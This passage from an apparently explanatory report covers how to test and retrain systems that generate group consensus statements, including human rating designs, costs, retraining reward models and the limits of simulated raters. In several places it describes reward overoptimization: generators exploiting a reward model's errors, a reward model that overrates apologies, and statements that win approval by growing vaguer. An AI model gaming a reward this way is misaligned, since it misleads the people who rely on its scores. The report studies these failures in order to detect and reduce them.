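| Each group rates all five, c = 0.3 | 173 | 865 | £12,000 |
| Each group rates all five, c = 0.5 | 124 | 620 | £9,000 |

The costs are based on Bakker and colleagues' study, which recruited 3,211 participants in 746 groups for about £46,000, or roughly £14 per person. That total covered both training and evaluation, and participants were paid an average of £15 an hour. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, but a pilot with a few dozen groups would give a rough estimate.

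The table assumes that each group answers one question, but Bakker and colleagues' sessions covered four in 45 minutes to an hour. With five minutes for writing, up to two minutes of waiting and a minute per statement, four questions with five statements each would also fit into an hour. If a group's results on different questions were independent, 31 groups answering four questions each would give as much information as 124 groups answering one. The number of groups actually needed is somewhere between 31 and 124.

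Bakker and colleagues' consistency filter removed 31% of the participants in their evaluations, so a team that uses such a filter needs to recruit more people and allow time for the repeat ratings. It should also report results with and without the filter.

A target of 0.2 points is also fairly coarse. Bakker and colleagues measured a gain from choosing among sixteen drafts that corresponds to only about 0.1 points, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes four times as many groups, or 494 groups at about £35,000, even when $c$ is 0.5. If approval grows with the expected maximum of normal draws, going from 16 drafts to 64 adds about a third as much as going from 1 to 16, so detecting that gain would take about nine times as many groups as detecting the first. Most teams can afford to find out whether a much stronger setting does substantial harm,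 but not to locate the peak precisely, so the strengths they test should be far apart.

With 124 groups, the 95% confidence interval around a difference between two strengths extends about 0.14 points in each direction. If statements selected from 16 drafts and from 64 drafts get the same average rating, the result rules out a gain of 0.2 points from the larger pool but not a gain of 0.1. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that approval has leveled off. The team should decide beforehand the largest gain it would ignore, and stop when the upper end of the interval is below that value.

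Choosing the strength with the highest average rating creates its own small winner's curse. Even if all five strengths were equally good, the highest average rating in the 124-group design would be about 0.06 points too high. The team can test the chosen strength on another set of groups before reporting how well it does.

People may also judge a statement differently when they see it with four others. A statement that praises the group might seem pleasant alone but hollow next to a plainer one. In actual use, members will probably see only one statement. Because the order is random, the team can compare the strengths using only the first statement each group saw. This comparison has less data, but if it disagrees strongly with the full results, those results may not reflect actual use.

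Bakker and colleagues also had each group rate statements from all four models in their main evaluation. They analyzed the ratings with an ordinal regression, which doesn't assume that the steps between adjacent ratings are equal. The regression let typical ratings and the differences between models vary by person and by question. Its formula has no term for the group or the statement. A team running the test should add one, because five people's ratings of the same unusually good statement aren't independent evidence about the generator.

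### What to ask besides agreement

The test should include the earlier check for vagueness, in which members say what the statement implies about a specific proposal. The team can then plot both approval and the share of members who give the same answer against the amount of optimization. If approval rises while this share falls, the statements are gaining approval by becoming vaguer.

*Habermolt* provides some evidence of this trade-off. It compares ten ways of producing a single statement, using ten deliberations from its platform. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and whether a policymaker could draft a policy from it. No method did best on both. The sample is small and no people judged the statements, but the result is a good reason to measure the two separately.

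Members should also rate how fairly the statement reports their view. Someone who opposes a smoking ban might give a statement supporting one a 2 for agreement but a 6 for fairness if it describes their objection accurately before rejecting it. The question has to be concrete, such as "Does the statement describe your view correctly, including where you disagree with the group?", because a general quality rating may partly reflect agreement. Members can only vouch for their own views, so the opinion-exclusion test is still useful for checking whether the statement depends on those views at all.

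Agreement may also weaken under criticism. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's revised statements won more approval than the initial ones, even after controlling for participants' extra time and effort. The whole process, including the critiques, took about 15 minutes per question. A test of optimization can instead have members write the strongest objection they can think of and then rate the same statement again, without a revision. Suppose agreement with the reference model's statement drops from 5.0 to 4.8, while agreement with a heavily optimized one drops from 5.4 to 4.7. Members rated the optimized statement higher than the reference at first, but lower once they had thought about its weaknesses.

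Asking people again a week later can reveal the same problem by showing whether they still agree. Bakker and colleagues collected their repeat ratings in a single session. Some people won't return, and those who do may be more satisfied or more interested in politics. But if each member rated every strength, anyone who drops out is missing from all the conditions, so the comparison between strengths remains fair among those who return.

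### Retraining on the newest statements

If the test shows a widening gap, the team can optimize less or improve the predictor. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), explains why predictors, which it calls reward models, need updating. A reward model is first trained on outputs from the initial model, most of which deserve low scores, so it becomes unreliable at the high scores that optimization pushes outputs toward. The usual remedy is to have people rate outputs from the newly optimized generator, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The review calls this effective but expensive and slow.

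Bakker and colleagues stopped after two such rounds and recruited new participants for every session to expose the system to diverse opinions. The Habermas Machine's generator went through three rounds of fine-tuning. Retraining should help most with the highest-scoring statements, which barely affect overall accuracy, so the small gain from Bakker and colleagues' second round doesn't show that retraining is pointless. But choosing among sixteen drafts produces few statements unlike the training data, so these systems may not have needed many rounds.

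*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most detailed study of repeated retraining. The researchers trained a language model with 410 million parameters to follow instructions, optimizing it against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied preference labels for 1,000 new pairs of answers from the latest version of the language model. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized the language model against it.

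Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high divergence when each round restarted from the original generator. The improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every variant tested.

Retraining the predictor on the combined data from all rounds worked best. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons reduce overoptimization. But retraining on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also clearly beat the first round, which had used the same number, because the new data covered the kind of text the generator had started to write. These datasets are small, so a team that starts with 10,000 comparisons may gain less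 from further rounds.

The safest approach was to return to the original generator at the start of every round. When the researchers continued from the latest version instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier and later versions led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

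*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar danger for direct preference optimization, which trains without a reward model. If each round's generator becomes the next round's reference model, any errors it has learned from noisy preferences carry over and can grow. Yet resetting the reference model in this way clearly improved one of Ackermann and colleagues' models. These findings are compatible if resetting is safe only while the current generator is still good. A team should therefore have people test a version before making it the new reference model.

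Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. At high divergence, the distributions moved apart again in every round, even in rounds where the average scores had come much closer. A team testing with people should likewise examine the distribution of ratings as well as the average, for instance by counting how many members give a statement a 1 or a 2.

People's ratings cost far more than a gold model's labels, which are almost free. Bakker and colleagues' training sessions cost about £22,000 for 1,524 people at £14 each, and produced 10,434 usable pairs, or about £2 per pair. Another round the size of their second, with 3,795 pairs, would cost about £8,000.

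A team can lower this cost by training on ratings it has collected for testing. In the design with 124 groups, each of the 620 members rates five statements, which gives ten pairs per person and 6,200 in all. Many of these pairs compare a plain draft with a heavily optimized one, which is where the predictor most needs correcting. Ratings used for training can't then be used to test the new predictor, so every round needs new groups.

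Some recent methods update the reward model during training without waiting for new human ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. Its method feeds the generator's internal states into the reward model, so the reward adapts as the generator changes. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts the generator's newest responses into good and bad ones, discards ambiguous cases and trains on the rest. This might improve a reward model that is mostly right. But if the reward model overrates apologies, it may put apologetic statements in the good group and reinforce the error, which ratings from new people would correct.

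### Using language models as raters

Simulated raters would make testing and retraining much cheaper. A team could give a language model each member's opinion, ask it to rate the statements as that person would, and test a thousand drafts in an afternoon. But a simulated rater is also an endorsement predictor with its own errors, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse at predicting endorsement than the Habermas Machine's small fine-tuned model.

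Shao (2026) gives a stronger warning in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. The task was a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 groups that had discussed the puzzle and replaced each participant with a language model agent that started from that person's initial answer. The agents then discussed the puzzle, and the same code scored the human and agent groups.

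A simple comparison of people and agents would exaggerate the difference, because about a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, and one silent person with an outdated answer prevents full agreement. Shao therefore looked separately at the 45 groups in which everyone had spoken. People reached full consensus in 51.1% of these groups. Agents reached it in 85.2% when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% when it ran in its reasoning mode, differences of 34 and 44 percentage points. A comparison of 98 groups based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same differences.

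When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning mode still reached consensus in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, so correctness does not explain the agreement. A team that used such groups to test consensus statements could easily mistake the agents' tendency to agree for evidence that the text is good.

These results may not carry over directly to rating statements. Shao's task has a correct answer, nearly all the runs used one model, and Shao chose the two fairer comparisons after seeing the data. Shao also mentions that agents converged too little on a subjective task, so simulated raters could agree too little on political questions. Simulated raters also need not talk to one another. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, consensus fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode.

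Agents can also be too similar before any discussion begins. On the *Habermolt* platform, opinions that agents wrote from stored information about their users resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 compared with 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If simulated members vary less than real ones, tests that use them will underestimate how strongly the least satisfied person objects.

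Blair and Larson also relied on simulated members to evaluate their piece-by-piece method. They prompted a language model to write in each member's voice and calculated the statement's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Their main measure is the highest perplexity among the members, so lower scores are better. Their best search method scored 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four drafts and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements.

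The comparison favors the search because the search optimized the same kind of score from the same language model. Blair and Larson also checked whether such scores match people's opinions, using existing data from 42 people who had each rated five statements on abortion. The correlation rose as the model received more of a person's written opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low.

Their additional experiments include an outside check. Gemma 2, a Google model, wrote the statements, and they calculated perplexity with both Gemma and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. For best-of-n selection, the averages were:

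| Drafts | Perplexity according to Gemma | Perplexity according to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 |

Going from 5 drafts to 20 lowered Gemma's figure by 29% but Llama's by only 5%. This difference would be expected if selection was partly exploiting Gemma's peculiarities, and it is the closest thing in this research to an overoptimization curve for consensus statements. The evidence is weak because each average covers only five scenarios with three runs each, and the results vary a lot.

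The ranking of the methods also depended on the judge. The main search method beat the best of ten drafts on perplexity computed with Gemma (7.84 to 9.03, where lower is better), but lost on perplexity computed with Llama (10.16 to 7.67) and when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on behalf of each member. The best of fifty drafts came first on all three measures. Blair and Larson's search may still produce fairer statements, but only real members can settle that. They recommend treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision, until people understand the methods better.

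Selecting for low perplexity may also favor bland statements, since familiar phrases are predictable whoever is speaking. In a test with 41 simulated residents of a Kentucky county, the search produced a statement calling for better roads, more affordable housing and a welcoming community, with a perplexity of 3.29. The Habermas Machine's method, run with the same language model, produced a statement with more specific measures, such as traffic cameras and renters' rights, and a perplexity of 14.08. Residents might well prefer the more specific statement, or at least learn more from it.

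Before a human test, simulated raters can still expose faulty prompts and help a team decide which optimization strengths to try, especially if they come from a different model family than the predictor. If their ratings fall as optimization increases, the team should test with people at lower strengths first. Even if their ratings rise, the team needs human ratings before it optimizes harder. The team can also collect both human and simulated ratings for the first 50 groups and check whether they change in the same way between strengths. If people prefer statements chosen from 16 drafts to those chosen from 1,000, but simulated raters prefer the latter, the team can't rely on the simulated ratings to decide how far to optimize.
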